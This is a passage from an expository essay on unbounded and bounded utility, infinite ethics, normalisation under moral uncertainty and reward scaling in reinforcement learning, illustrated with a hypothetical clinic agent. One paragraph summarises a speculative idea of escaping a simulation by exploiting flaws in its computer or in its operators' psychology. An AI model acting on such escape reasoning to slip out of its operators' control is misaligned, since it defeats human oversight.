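In all other cases the bet is void, and the series continues in the same way. Each bet has an expected gain of 1, but an agent that takes them all loses exactly 1 overall. If the first tails is on toss 3, for example, the agent loses 1 on the first bet, wins 32 on the third and loses 32 on the fourth.

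An agent that takes only the first 20 bets has an expected gain of 20. It has about one chance in a million of gaining 22 million, and otherwise it loses 1. Each further bet makes the possible gain larger and less likely, and over infinitely many bets the chance of any gain falls to zero. Lopez-Wild attributes the loss to the stakes having no limit. The expected gain from the first n bets is n, but the expected gain from the whole series is −1, so the value of the whole series isn't the limit of the values of the first n bets. The forum post *Trust in Bayes* points out that the argument requires only that utility keep rising without limit, so utility needn't be linear and no outcome needs to have infinite utility.

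Arntzenius and colleagues argue that an agent may accept each bet by itself without having to accept the whole series. They compare McGee's bets to an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many pieces as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. She is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all, she has to leave. If she decides about all the pieces at once, she should choose a finite number, though no finite number is best. If she decides about them one at a time and can't commit herself in advance, she may end up having to leave without making any irrational choice. They conclude that a sure loss from infinitely many bets doesn't show that unbounded utility is irrational.

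*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* uses McGee's bets to defend bounded utility, but concedes that nobody has time to make infinitely many. One of its commenters compares the paradox to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + …, which seems to be infinitely positive or infinitely negative depending on how you group the terms. Nobody concludes from this that there is a largest whole number. McGee's bets threaten the clinic agent much less than de Blanc's theorems do, because each bet has a clear value and the agent can stop after any number of them. If de Blanc's theorems make the expected utility of an antibiotics order undefined, the agent has a problem the first time it considers that order.

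### Christiano's impossibility results

Christiano shows that the conflict doesn't depend on expected utility theory. His first result concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, and it doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, can compare every pair of lotteries or has transitive preferences. He proves that three conditions are inconsistent:

- **Antisymmetry:** the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
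- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, in the sense that the agent would give up any of them for an even chance of the next one or a fixed starting point.
- **Dominance:** if the agent prefers each lottery in one list to the matching lottery in another, it prefers a mixture of the first list to the same mixture of the second, even if the lists are infinite.

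Suppose a lottery adds 0 lives with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. The linear agent prefers an even chance of 1 life or none to no lives, an even chance of 3 or none to 1 life, and an even chance of 9 or none to 3 lives. If we replace every prize in the lottery with the gamble that the agent prefers to it, the new lottery is better by dominance. But the new lottery also has a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, and so on, so it is the same lottery. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to that same lottery, which antisymmetry rules out.

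A second result replaces dominance with a weaker condition: a mixture of lotteries is better than a fixed outcome if every lottery in it is better, and worse if every lottery in it is worse. This result requires outcomes that are unbounded in both directions. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of a gain of 1, a 1/4 chance of a loss of 3, a 1/8 chance of a gain of 9, a 1/16 chance of a loss of 27, and so on. If the agent pairs each gain with the loss that follows it, every pair is bad on average, so the lottery is worse than no change. If it sets aside the first gain and pairs each loss with the gain that follows it, the first gain and every pair are good on average, so the lottery is better than no change. The result doesn't apply to the clinic agent, because the number of lives going well can't fall below zero, but it would apply to an agent that also counted suffering.

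In a third version, Christiano assumes only transitivity and two mild conditions on mixtures. One of these conditions is that if an agent is indifferent between an outcome and each of several lotteries, it is also indifferent between that outcome and any mixture of the lotteries. These assumptions are also inconsistent with unbounded gains and losses.

The table shows what an agent gives up under each of the escapes that Christiano and his commenters discuss.

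| Escape | What it gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the utility function | Unbounded utilities | The agent may really have such preferences |
| Treat infinitely good lotteries as incomparable | Dominance | Once its prospects are infinitely good, the agent doesn't care about an extra good in every possible world |
| Ignore small probabilities | Dominance, even for finite mixtures | Mixing lotteries can push an outcome below the threshold and reverse a preference |
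| Allow unbounded utilities in one direction only | Unbounded utilities in both directions | The first result still applies |
| Restrict which lotteries the agent compares | Preferences over all probability distributions | The agent's actual beliefs may not be among those allowed |
| Stop describing uncertainty with probabilities | Preferences over lotteries | The agent needs a new theory of decision |

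Christiano considers the last escape the most appealing for someone who insists on unbounded utilities. One commenter finds it nihilistic and doubts that any replacement would be satisfactory. Another would give up Christiano's dominance conditions for infinite mixtures but keep stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of reaching each level of value. In a later addition, Christiano says he has become more sympathetic to violating his dominance conditions, though he would still find it jarring.

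### Keeping the expected value finite

An unbounded function causes none of these problems if very good outcomes are unlikely enough. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives the example of an agent that values each planet at 1 and believes the universe contains exactly n planets with probability 2^(−n). The universe could contain any number of planets, so utility has no upper limit, but the expected utility is only 2. The commenter says most of the problems with unbounded functions disappear when the expected value is finite.

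A reply to this comment objects that the agent needs a very strange prior that penalises large things. The prior is indeed strange. If the clinic agent used it for lives, its probability for a world of at least a trillion lives would be a decimal point followed by about 300 billion zeros. No news report could overcome so low a probability, so the agent would never have believed in the larger world.

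A finite expectation doesn't require such an extreme prior. If the probability of exactly n lives were proportional to 1/n³, the expected number would be finite, and a world of at least a trillion lives would have a probability of about 4 × 10^(−25), which strong evidence could overcome. In general, the probability of at least n lives has to fall somewhat faster than 1/n. The leverage penalty just misses this condition, because it gives a probability of about 1/n to having power over n people. Each further factor of ten then adds roughly the same amount to the expected number of people affected, so the expectation is still infinite.

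De Blanc's first theorem implies that a linear agent's expected utilities are finite only if its prior either excludes some computable environments or gives some of them probabilities that fall faster than any computable bound. Such a prior would penalize a world's size far more than the complexity of its description. Christiano doubts that a reasonable person believes anything like this. In a discussion under his post, he says his own beliefs about the number of happy people seem to diverge in the same way as the St Petersburg game.

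He also distinguishes the size of the world from the agent's influence over it. One decision may be very unlikely to affect an enormous number of people, but if that is possible, it is also possible for just as many people to live ordinary lives and make their own separate decisions. A penalty on influence is therefore easier to defend than a penalty on size. For a linear agent, a penalty on influence may be enough. If the agent compares its options case by case, the lives it can't affect cancel, and only the expected difference it makes has to be finite. The utility of each option considered separately would still have no finite expected value.

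### When the total is infinite

Every possible world considered so far has contained a finite number of lives. If the universe is infinite and has life throughout, the total value is infinite, and saving the five patients leaves it unchanged, because under the usual arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or subtracting a finite amount makes no difference. If our acts have only finite effects, a theory that ranks acts by the total value of the world therefore treats them all as equally good. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). If the world also contains an infinite amount of suffering, the total value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

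If the linear agent gives an infinite world even one chance in a million, both options have infinite expected utility, so being unsure that the world is infinite doesn't help it choose. Uncertainty does help an agent with the function u. An infinite world has the maximum utility of 1 whether or not the patients survive, so the two options tie exactly if the agent is certain that the world is infinite. If it gives some probability to a world of only a million lives and values nothing but lives, it places the order, because saving the patients raises utility only in that small world. If it also values the electricity needed to place the order at 10^(−9), it saves the patients only when the probability of the small world is greater than about one in 1,250.

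Some people suggest replacing ordinary infinity with hyperreal numbers, where an infinite number plus five is larger than the original number. A commenter on Christiano's post thinks hyperreals are perfect for comparing infinite universes, but agrees with Christiano that they don't solve the problems with St Petersburg lotteries, which have infinite expected value even though every prize is finite.

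### Comparing infinite worlds region by region

A more common repair compares two infinite worlds within a finite region and then lets the region grow. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed an influential version in 1997. On their view, one world is better than another if it has the higher total in every sufficiently large region. In the clinic case, every region that includes the clinic has five more lives in the world where the agent places the order. The agent therefore prefers to place the order by the same amount as in a finite world. What happens in distant galaxies cancels within each region, so the agent never has to subtract one infinite total from another.

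Effects that spread make infinite worlds harder to compare. Saving five people may slightly change whom others meet, when they have children and, eventually, who exists in every later century. If these changes go on forever and are as likely to be good as bad, the difference in value between the world where the five are saved and the world where they are not may keep switching between positive and negative as the region compared grows, so neither world remains better. The agent can avoid this by calculating the expected difference within each region before expanding the region. The unpredictable effects then average to zero, leaving an expected difference of five.

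In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that there are reasonable prospects for extending theories that add up value to infinite worlds. Under many such extensions, an agent that can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if the rest did not exist. This preserves everyday choices and the usual arguments for prioritizing the long-term future. They also describe unlikely but possible physical scenarios in which an act has infinitely many predictable effects, and regard the resulting problems as unsolved.

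These problems are easy to see when an act affects infinitely many places. Suppose an endless row of towns runs east and west from the clinic, and a programme would add one good life in each town to the east and remove one in each town to the west. If we add up the effects over a region that grows equally in both directions, the gains and losses cancel. If the region grows twice as fast to the east, the net gain increases without limit. Any rule that picks one way to expand the region is arbitrary, but requiring all of them to agree leaves the programme unranked.

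The agent must also decide whether to compare outcomes by place, time or person. The philosopher James Cain raised this problem in 1995. In a hospital version of it, infinitely many patients live for ever. Under one plan, they are all healthy at first, and on day n the nth patient becomes ill and never recovers. On any day, finitely many patients are ill and infinitely many are well, but each patient is well for only finitely many days and ill for infinitely many. Under a second plan, everyone is ill at first, and on day n the nth patient recovers for good. Comparing the plans day by day favours the first, while comparing them patient by patient favours the second.

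Another drawback concerns impartiality. *Problems and solutions in infinite ethics* describes an infinite population as an endless list of utilities, one for each generation, and reports several proofs that no ordering of such lists meets every reasonable requirement. One requirement, strong Pareto, is that a change is an improvement if it makes one generation better off and none worse off. This can conflict with impartiality. Suppose every even-numbered generation has a utility of 1 and every odd-numbered generation has 0. Raising the first generation to 1 is an improvement by strong Pareto. But both lists contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging the generations turns one list into the other. If it doesn't matter which generation has which utility, the two lists should be equally good. Region-by-region comparison avoids the contradiction by letting an infinite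 rearrangement change a world's value, although swapping finitely many generations still makes no difference.

The repair also works much better for a linear agent than for one with the function u. Within a region, options differ by a finite number of lives, which a linear agent can use directly. If the other agent applied u to the total in each region, the difference would shrink towards zero as the region grew. It could instead apply a bounded function to the difference itself, but this can give it circular preferences when it compares options in pairs.

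### Physical limits

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that these problems don't arise for real decisions, because the amount of value that anyone can affect is finite. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so we can never reach anything that is now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away, even at the speed of light. Time is also limited, because matter and black holes eventually decay and leave isolated particles that can't support life or computation. A region of finite size and energy can also store only a finite amount of information, which the Bekenstein bound limits to about 8 × 10^121 bits for the reachable universe.

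If there are only finitely many ways to arrange the reachable universe, even the linear agent's utility function has a maximum over those arrangements, so the St Petersburg project has a finite value. For example, if at most 10^122 lives could ever exist and the project's prizes were capped at that number, the project would add about 406 lives on average. The linear agent would still let 400 patients die to start the project, but it could compare the project with any other option.

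Sandberg and Manheim also consider people who regard one good as infinitely better than another. If at most M units of any good can exist, finite numbers can represent these preferences. For three goods, they give the lowest a value of 1 per unit, the next M + 1 and the highest M² + 1. The last figure is slightly too small. With M equal to 10, one unit of the highest good is worth 101, which is less than the combined value of 120 for ten units of each of the other two. A value of (M + 1)² fixes this, so their conclusion that finite numbers are enough still holds.

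They also argue for limiting probabilities, using the example of Robert, who gives up one dollar for a 10^(−100) chance of receiving 100 billion dollars. Even if bank statements, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows gave him evidence of 10^50 to 1 that he had won, he would still be almost certain that he hadn't. They think it absurd to gamble on an outcome that one could never come to believe had happened. A finite universe can contain only a finite amount of evidence, so they propose that decisions should ignore probabilities too small for any possible evidence to overcome.

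The physics behind this argument could be wrong, and Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that any nonzero probability of physics that allows infinite value makes the expected value infinite again. They consider such physics unlikely, partly because it would need several independent changes to current theory. For example, the accelerating expansion would have to weaken and protons would have to be stable. But the possibility still matters in Robert's case, because astronomers could find evidence that the expansion was slowing. De Blanc's theorem also still applies to an agent that uses a universal prior, which includes every computable environment and not just those that fit current physics. The argument helps only an agent that rules out other kinds of physics or gives up maximising expected value across them. Sandberg and Manheim do question whether an agent should be risk-neutral about a gamble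 it can never repeat.

Sandberg and Manheim also assume that only an act's causal effects matter. Some decision theories take into account that similar agents in unreachable places will probably make the same choice. They accept that in some proposed cosmologies these theories could give a choice infinite value, though they find it perverse to base ethics on them.

Even if an agent can reach only a finite amount of value, the universe may contain infinitely many lives. A linear agent can ignore the lives it can't reach by comparing worlds region by region. But an agent that applies u to the whole universe, and is certain that the universe contains infinitely many lives, still faces an exact tie between its options, however little it can reach.

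## Putting small and large worlds on one scale

So far, the clinic agent has applied one utility function to every world it considers possible, and that function fixes how a life in a small world compares with a life in a large one. Under the linear function they count equally, and under u and v a life counts for less when many others exist. Another approach gives each possible world its own scale, so that an unlikely but enormous world can't determine everything the agent does.

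Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.999 that the world is small, in which case the best and worst outcomes it could bring about differ by 10^10 lives. It has a credence of 0.001 that the world is large, in which case they differ by 10^40 lives. Act A gains 1 per cent of that difference if the world is small and nothing if it is large. Act B gains 1 per cent of the difference if the world is large and nothing if it is small.

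| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count lives | 0.999 × 10^8 | 0.001 × 10^38 | B wins by about 10^27 to 1 |
| Divide by each world's span | 0.999 × 0.01 | 0.001 × 0.01 | A wins by about 1,000 to 1 |

The second method is range normalisation, which gives the worst available outcome in each world a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. An agent that counts lives prefers B once its credence in the large world exceeds about 10^(−30), whereas an agent that uses range normalisation prefers B only if that credence exceeds one half.

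The two methods agree once the agent knows which world it is in, but they can disagree while it is unsure, because range normalisation divides by a different number in each world. With this normalisation, a life counts for 10^(−10) in the small world and 10^(−40) in the large one. If the worlds were equally likely, the agent would rather save one life in the small world than any number below 10^30 in the large one.

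A life therefore counts for less where more lives are at stake. If the worst outcome in each world is that nobody lives, the agent even prefers a small world with 10^10 lives to a large world with 10^39 lives, because the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.1.

### Methods for comparing moral theories

Philosophers developed these methods for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person might choose the option with the highest average value across theories, Σ P(T) × V_T(A), where P(T) is the probability that theory T is true and V_T(A) is the value of option A under T. But a theory's preferences fix its values only up to a positive affine transformation, so they don't determine the size of its units relative to another theory's.

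Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* how much can depend on the units used to compare theories. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism values the average. If we choose units so that the two theories assign the same value to any world with one person, then raising everyone's welfare by one unit in a world of eight billion people is worth eight billion under the total theory and one under the average theory. The total theory then determines almost everything, even for someone who thinks the average theory is much more likely to be true. If we instead choose units so that the theories match for worlds of 10^100 people, the average theory determines almost everything.

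They want theories with equal credence to have equal influence over decisions, which they call the principle of equal say. Range and variance normalisation are two ways to make this precise:

- range: V′(A) = (V(A) − min V) / (max V − min V)
- variance: V′(A) = (V(A) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average value of the options, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average.

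Range normalisation ignores everything between the extremes. In one of their examples, Sophie gives 1 per cent credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. The ban sorts nearly all acts into permissible and forbidden ones, so the difference between lying and telling the truth spans its whole range. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban is only one in a hundred million.

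Variance normalisation gives the ban less weight, because its values cluster at the two ends and its standard deviation is large compared with its range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour this method. They represent each theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for the value of each option, and measure its distance from the nearest theory that is indifferent between all options. If they use straight-line distance, setting every theory at the same distance gives them all the same variance. Another common measure of distance leads to range normalisation, so this argument alone doesn't settle which method to use. Their other argument concerns how much a tiny increase in a theory's credence improves decisions by that theory's own standards. Under certain assumptions, only variance normalisation makes this improvement equal for all theories.

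The choice between the two methods matters much less when the worlds differ greatly in size. Suppose the clinic agent has a hundred equally weighted options in each world. In the small world, half the options lie at each end of the span. In the large one, 98 lie in the middle and one lies at each end. The standard deviation is then half the span in the small world and about 7 per cent of it in the large one. With variance normalisation, A still beats B, but by about 141 to 1 instead of 999 to 1.

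### Which options set the scale

An agent can normalise separately for each decision or once for all the decisions it might face. Separate normalisation leads to circular preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this for three moral theories, but their numbers work equally well for three possible worlds:

| | World 1 (credence 0.4) | World 2 (credence 0.3) | World 3 (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
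| Programme P | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Programme Q | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Programme R | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the agent compares only two programmes, normalisation gives the better one the same lead in every world, however many lives are involved. The agent therefore picks the programme more likely to be better. Its credence is 0.7 that Q is better than P, 0.7 that R is better than Q, and 0.6 that P is better than R, so its preferences form a cycle. Normalising each decision separately also prevents any decision from having higher stakes than another, even though choosing whether to lie, for example, may matter far more to a follower of Kant than to a utilitarian.

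Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to average the range or variance over all the decisions an agent might face, although they admit this is much harder in practice. For a linear agent, the average may not exist. If the number of lives at stake has no limit, the range is infinite, and the variance can be too, even under a prior such as 1/n³ that keeps the expected number of lives finite.

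Options that nobody would choose can also affect the result. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that this is true of every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow one theory. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.6 in a world where P is the best programme and Q the worst, and 0.4 in a world where the reverse is true. P scores 0.6 and Q scores 0.4, so the agent chooses P. Adding a terrible programme that doubles the range in the first world and ties with P in the second puts Q halfway up the first world's scale. Q's score rises to 0.7, and the agent switches to Q.

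Equal say is also harder to justify for worlds than for moral theories. Two theories may have no common unit, so a person who is unsure between them needs some way to choose one. Lives in small and large worlds already share a unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that a theory under which little is at stake should have little influence. This objection applies at least as well to worlds. A designer who gives each world equal say is making a substantive choice to count each life for less in larger worlds.

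### Trading influence between possible universes

An agent with more than one goal faces a further problem, because its goals may depend differently on how large the world is. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a proposal that Bostrom suggested for people who give credence to several moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result.

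In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) recalls his 2014 argument about the trades such delegates would make. People once thought our universe might support unlimited computation, but he uses an estimate of about 10^120 operations before life becomes impossible. He imagines two people before this discovery who give equal probability to 10^120 operations and to at least 3^^^3. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes.

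Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve his whole fortune of $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. If the two outcomes are equally likely, Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom loses the same amount, but by his own values he comes out ahead if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the larger universe.

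Someone with moral uncertainty is a bit like Tom and Eve combined. Before the discovery, the delegates who cared most about the number of future lives would have traded their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. We now seem to live in the small one. If the person honours the trade, the other delegates have control and give little weight to the astronomical number of lives our universe could still support.

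The clinic agent could make the same trade. Suppose its designers are unsure whether it should value lives everywhere or only those of the clinic's 2,000 patients, so they split its budget equally between a global goal and a local one. The agent again assigns credence 0.999 to the small world and 0.001 to the large one. Spending the whole budget on the global goal gains 1 per cent of the span in either world.

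| | Global share if small | Global share if large | Expected lives gained by the global goal | Expected share for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50% | 50% | 5 × 10^34 | 50% |
| Trade | 0% | 60% | 6 × 10^34 | 99.94% |

Both goals do better on average with the trade. But if the world turns out to be small, as the agent expects, the agent lets fifty million people elsewhere die so that it can spend its whole budget on 2,000 patients.

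The trade depends on the global goal being linear. If that goal used the function u instead, and the larger world already contained far more lives, each extra life would be worth far less there. The goal's delegates would then want the opposite trade, giving up influence in the large world.

Normalisation can produce the same result without bargaining. In the comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Dai asks what happens if an agent normalises its goals while unsure about the size of the universe and then learns the answer. In the clinic example, the global goal's range, averaged over the two worlds, is about 10^37 lives, while the local goal's range is 2,000 patients. After normalisation, everything the agent could do for its patients is worth 1, while everything it could do for the global goal is worth 1,000 in the large world and 10^(−27) in the small one. The agent therefore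 puts nearly all its effort into the global goal if it learns that the world is large, and into its patients if it learns that the world is small.

A reply in the same discussion suggests normalising each utility function U separately for each possible size x:

N(U, x) = E[U | π, x] − E[U | π′, x]

The agent divides U by N(U, x), the difference between what U's best policy π and a baseline policy π′ would achieve in a world of size x. The post's baseline picks one of the utility functions at random and follows the best policy for it. If the agent divides by the full span instead, each of its patients is worth five million lives elsewhere in the small world and 5 × 10^36 in the large one. The news can't make either goal dominate, but a life once again counts for less in a larger world. The agent may also turn down a trade that, judged before the news, would have advanced both goals.

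### Objections to the trade

Dai's argument requires people to honour a deal they never made, and some readers doubt that they need to. A philanthropist who learns that the universe is far larger than expected will give more to long-term projects even without a deal, because those projects now do more good. This explains why Tom's side should gain influence in a large universe, but not why it should lose nearly all its influence in a small one, where the 10^120 operations available are an enormous amount of computation by ordinary standards.

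Another objection is that the person may be unable to keep the bargain. Eve's delegates give up votes in the large universe, but people can tolerate only so much self-sacrifice before they stop working productively. If the person could not have worked any harder for future generations in the large universe, Tom's delegates would have gained nothing from the trade and had no reason to agree to it.

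Some readers take the result as evidence against the parliamentary model itself. But banning such trades may lead a person to choose an option that every one of their theories ranks below another available option, as the clinic agent does if it rejects the trade in the table. In a 2019 discussion, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called his question a central open problem for moral uncertainty and found it strange that philosophers had written so little about it.

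*Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that total utilitarians who reject the trade could look for value outside our universe. If every mathematically possible universe exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, some much larger universes may contain simulations of ours. Our descendants might escape into one of them by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of the beings who run it. Or those beings might let them out for moral or practical reasons. Beings elsewhere might also predict our decisions without simulating us in full, and our decisions could then affect what they do.

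Dai isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging, and he doesn't recommend spending resources on escape now. He first wants civilisation to become better at philosophy, with the help of advanced AI that can correct its users' philosophical errors. Civilisation could then eventually decide whether such plans make sense.

One reader replied that even someone who cares mostly about other universes should probably still protect the future of this one, since its resources could later support research or trade with agents elsewhere. This makes the practical difference smaller than it first appears, because someone who cares little about lives in our universe for their own sake might still have good reason to prevent human extinction.

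### Choosing a policy before learning

An agent can also choose a policy before it learns anything about the size of the world, with an act for each thing it might learn. The agent picks the policy π with the highest expected utility under its original probabilities:

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π(e))

where e is the evidence the agent would receive in world w.

For an agent with one fixed utility function, this often changes nothing. If its acts in each world affect only that world, the best policy consists of the same acts the agent would choose after updating on the evidence. For instance, the linear agent's policy is to save as many lives as it can in whichever world it is in.

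With two goals, it matters whether the agent commits before it learns how large the world is. If the clinic agent commits to the trade, it spends its whole budget on patients when the world turns out to be small. If it waits for the news and then gives each goal an equal share, it gets the no-trade outcome, which beforehand was the worse prospect for both goals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise a similar concern about normalising with an agent's current probabilities. Because these change as the agent learns, it might choose an option knowing that it will then wish it had chosen another. They prefer to use the agent's original probabilities throughout.

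One drawback of a fixed policy is that it must cover every discovery the agent could make, including discoveries about ethics that would change the weights of its goals. Another is that the trade still binds the clinic agent in the small world, even if its original credence in the large world was badly mistaken. A parliament that meets separately for each decision is easier to run, but it can't make trades across decisions.

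### Giving each place a weight

An agent can give every place in every possible universe a weight, with all the weights adding up to no more than one, rather than rescale each world after counting its lives. If the value at each place is bounded, the weighted total is bounded too, however large the universe.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* takes a related approach. It represents each possible universe as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and weights these sequences by the Solomonoff measure, a version of the universal prior that favors sequences produced by short programs. The agent judges its policies by their average utility under this measure, which it does not update on evidence. Its utility function is bounded, so the average is finite, which avoids the problem in de Blanc's theorems.

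The post's example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent values gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and discounts later ones. The post extends this goal to other universes by decoding each sequence as a history of the grid and rewarding regions that follow the game's rules and contain gliders. Changing the decoding method changes the expected values only by a bounded factor.

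This agent cares about the distant future more than you would expect from its discount, because a late moment in one universe is also the first moment of another universe in the collection. The moment counts more the more easily a program can specify it. An ordinary 100-digit number of seconds takes about 332 bits to specify. A special number of similar size might take only 30, and that moment would then count about 10^91 times as much.

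In his comments on the post, Dai asks why a moment should matter more because its date is easy to write down. He suggests that simplicity may limit how much a finite being can care about various places, but not determine how much it should care. He also asks why only a program's output should count, since a program that outputs a late moment still has to compute all the earlier ones. The reply is that some penalty on remote places is necessary because otherwise an agent would care mostly about Boltzmann brains, minds that form briefly by chance in an enormous universe. Dai agrees that there should be a penalty but sees no strong argument for this particular one.

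Simplicity weights affect typical places much as range normalisation does. Specifying one place takes about 33 bits if there are 10^10 places and 133 bits if there are 10^40, so a typical place in the larger world counts about 10^30 times less. But places with short descriptions keep much more of their weight, which doesn't happen under range normalisation.

News of a larger world affects the clinic only if the weights can change. If the agent divides them equally among however many places exist, the clinic's weight falls when the agent discovers more places. Suppose instead that, before it knows which regions contain people, the agent fixes a weight of 1/2 for the clinic's region, 1/4 for the next, 1/8 for the one after that, and so on. Each region can hold only a limited number of lives, and each life adds its region's weight to the agent's utility. Discovering people in the fortieth region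 then adds to the total without making the five patients count for less. But if the agent could save either its five patients or two trillion people in the fortieth region, it would save the five patients.

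## How training algorithms rescale rewards

An agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices if its designers multiply all its utilities by a thousand, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning often behaves differently if they multiply its rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error as an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The adjustment combines the rewards with quantities of fixed size, such as a step size or a bonus for acting at random, so multiplying the rewards can change what the agent learns.

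*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that A2C, a standard learning algorithm, scores 0.99 on a simple game called Catch with ordinary rewards. The score falls to 0.002 when every reward is 1,000 times larger, and to 0.008 when every reward is 1,000 times smaller.

### When small choices share a scale with large ones

Many algorithms reward some randomness so that the agent keeps trying new actions. Suppose an agent maximises its expected return, meaning the total reward that follows an action, plus τ × H. Here H is the entropy of its choice, a measure of how random the choice is. The best probabilities follow the softmax rule:

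π(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(b)/τ)

Q(a) is the expected return of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is the temperature. A constant added to every return cancels, as it does for an ideal agent, but multiplying every return by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

Suppose that an agent's return is 1 higher if it orders a clinic's antibiotics than if it doesn't, and that the returns in training span 10. The algorithm divides all returns by this span, so ordering has a normalised advantage of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.02, the agent places the order 99.3 per cent of the time. Then it discovers much larger projects, and its returns span 10,000. If the algorithm applies the new scale to everything, the advantage of ordering falls to 0.0001, and the agent places the order 50.1 per cent of the time. Even when one of two options has a return 100 higher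 than the other, the agent chooses it only 62 per cent of the time.

The patients lose their antibiotics even if the larger projects need none of the clinic's money or time. The loss depends on both the fixed temperature and the shared scale. Without the randomness, the agent would always place the order. If the algorithm did not rescale the returns and used a temperature of 0.2, the agent would place the order 99.3 per cent of the time both before and after the discovery.

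Fixed randomness also makes a bounded utility function more dangerous. An agent with the function u and a temperature of 2.5 × 10^(−7) saves the five patients 99.3 per cent of the time in a world of a million lives, but its choice is practically a coin toss in a world of a trillion. "Utility death" is therefore a fair description of what happens to a noisy maximiser, though not to an ideal one.

### Clipping and PopArt

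DQN, a 2015 algorithm, learned dozens of Atari games with a single set of settings, although their scores differ enormously. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but both counted as 1. Clipping keeps small rewards from looking negligible, but the agent then learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. A clinic agent trained this way would get the same reward for saving five patients as for saving a trillion.

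Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called PopArt. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on the normalised value (Y − μ)/σ. If σ jumped from 10 to 10,000 and nothing else changed, every prediction would become 1,000 times too large when converted back to the original units. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network at the same moment. If the prediction is σ(w·h + b) + μ, where h is the output of the earlier layers, the new weights are

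w′ = (σ/σ′) × w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

where σ′ and μ′ are the new estimates. If the mean stays at zero, a normalised output of 0.1 becomes 0.0001, and the prediction in original units is still 1. Apart from occasional random moves, DQN takes the action with the highest prediction, so the rescaling alone doesn't make it neglect the antibiotics. Errors in the network still could. A normalised error of 0.001 is worth 0.01 in original units before the change and 10 afterwards, which is enough to hide a difference of 1.

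Rare large values can also stop a network from learning about small ones. In one experiment, a network had to learn to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but in one of every 1,000 examples the right answer was 65,535. Without normalisation, the network had to learn in small steps to avoid damage from the large number, and it barely improved on the ordinary ones. With normalisation but no adjustment to the last layer, it could take steps ten times larger, but each large number spoiled its predictions for the small ones. The full method, which combines normalisation with the adjustment, did much better than either.

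PopArt matched or beat clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games, and it changed how the agent played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it went straight for a valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute PopArt's lower score partly to short-sightedness, since both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds.

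PopArt helped more when one agent had to learn all the games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent with PopArt and unclipped rewards reached a median of 101 per cent of the human score, while the same agent without PopArt stayed close to zero. On Catch, A2C fails when the rewards are 1,000 times larger, and adding PopArt raises its score to 0.996. PopArt doesn't help when the rewards are 1,000 times smaller. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compressing large values with a squashing function later worked better than PopArt on Atari and became the usual choice there.

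### Scaling by percentiles

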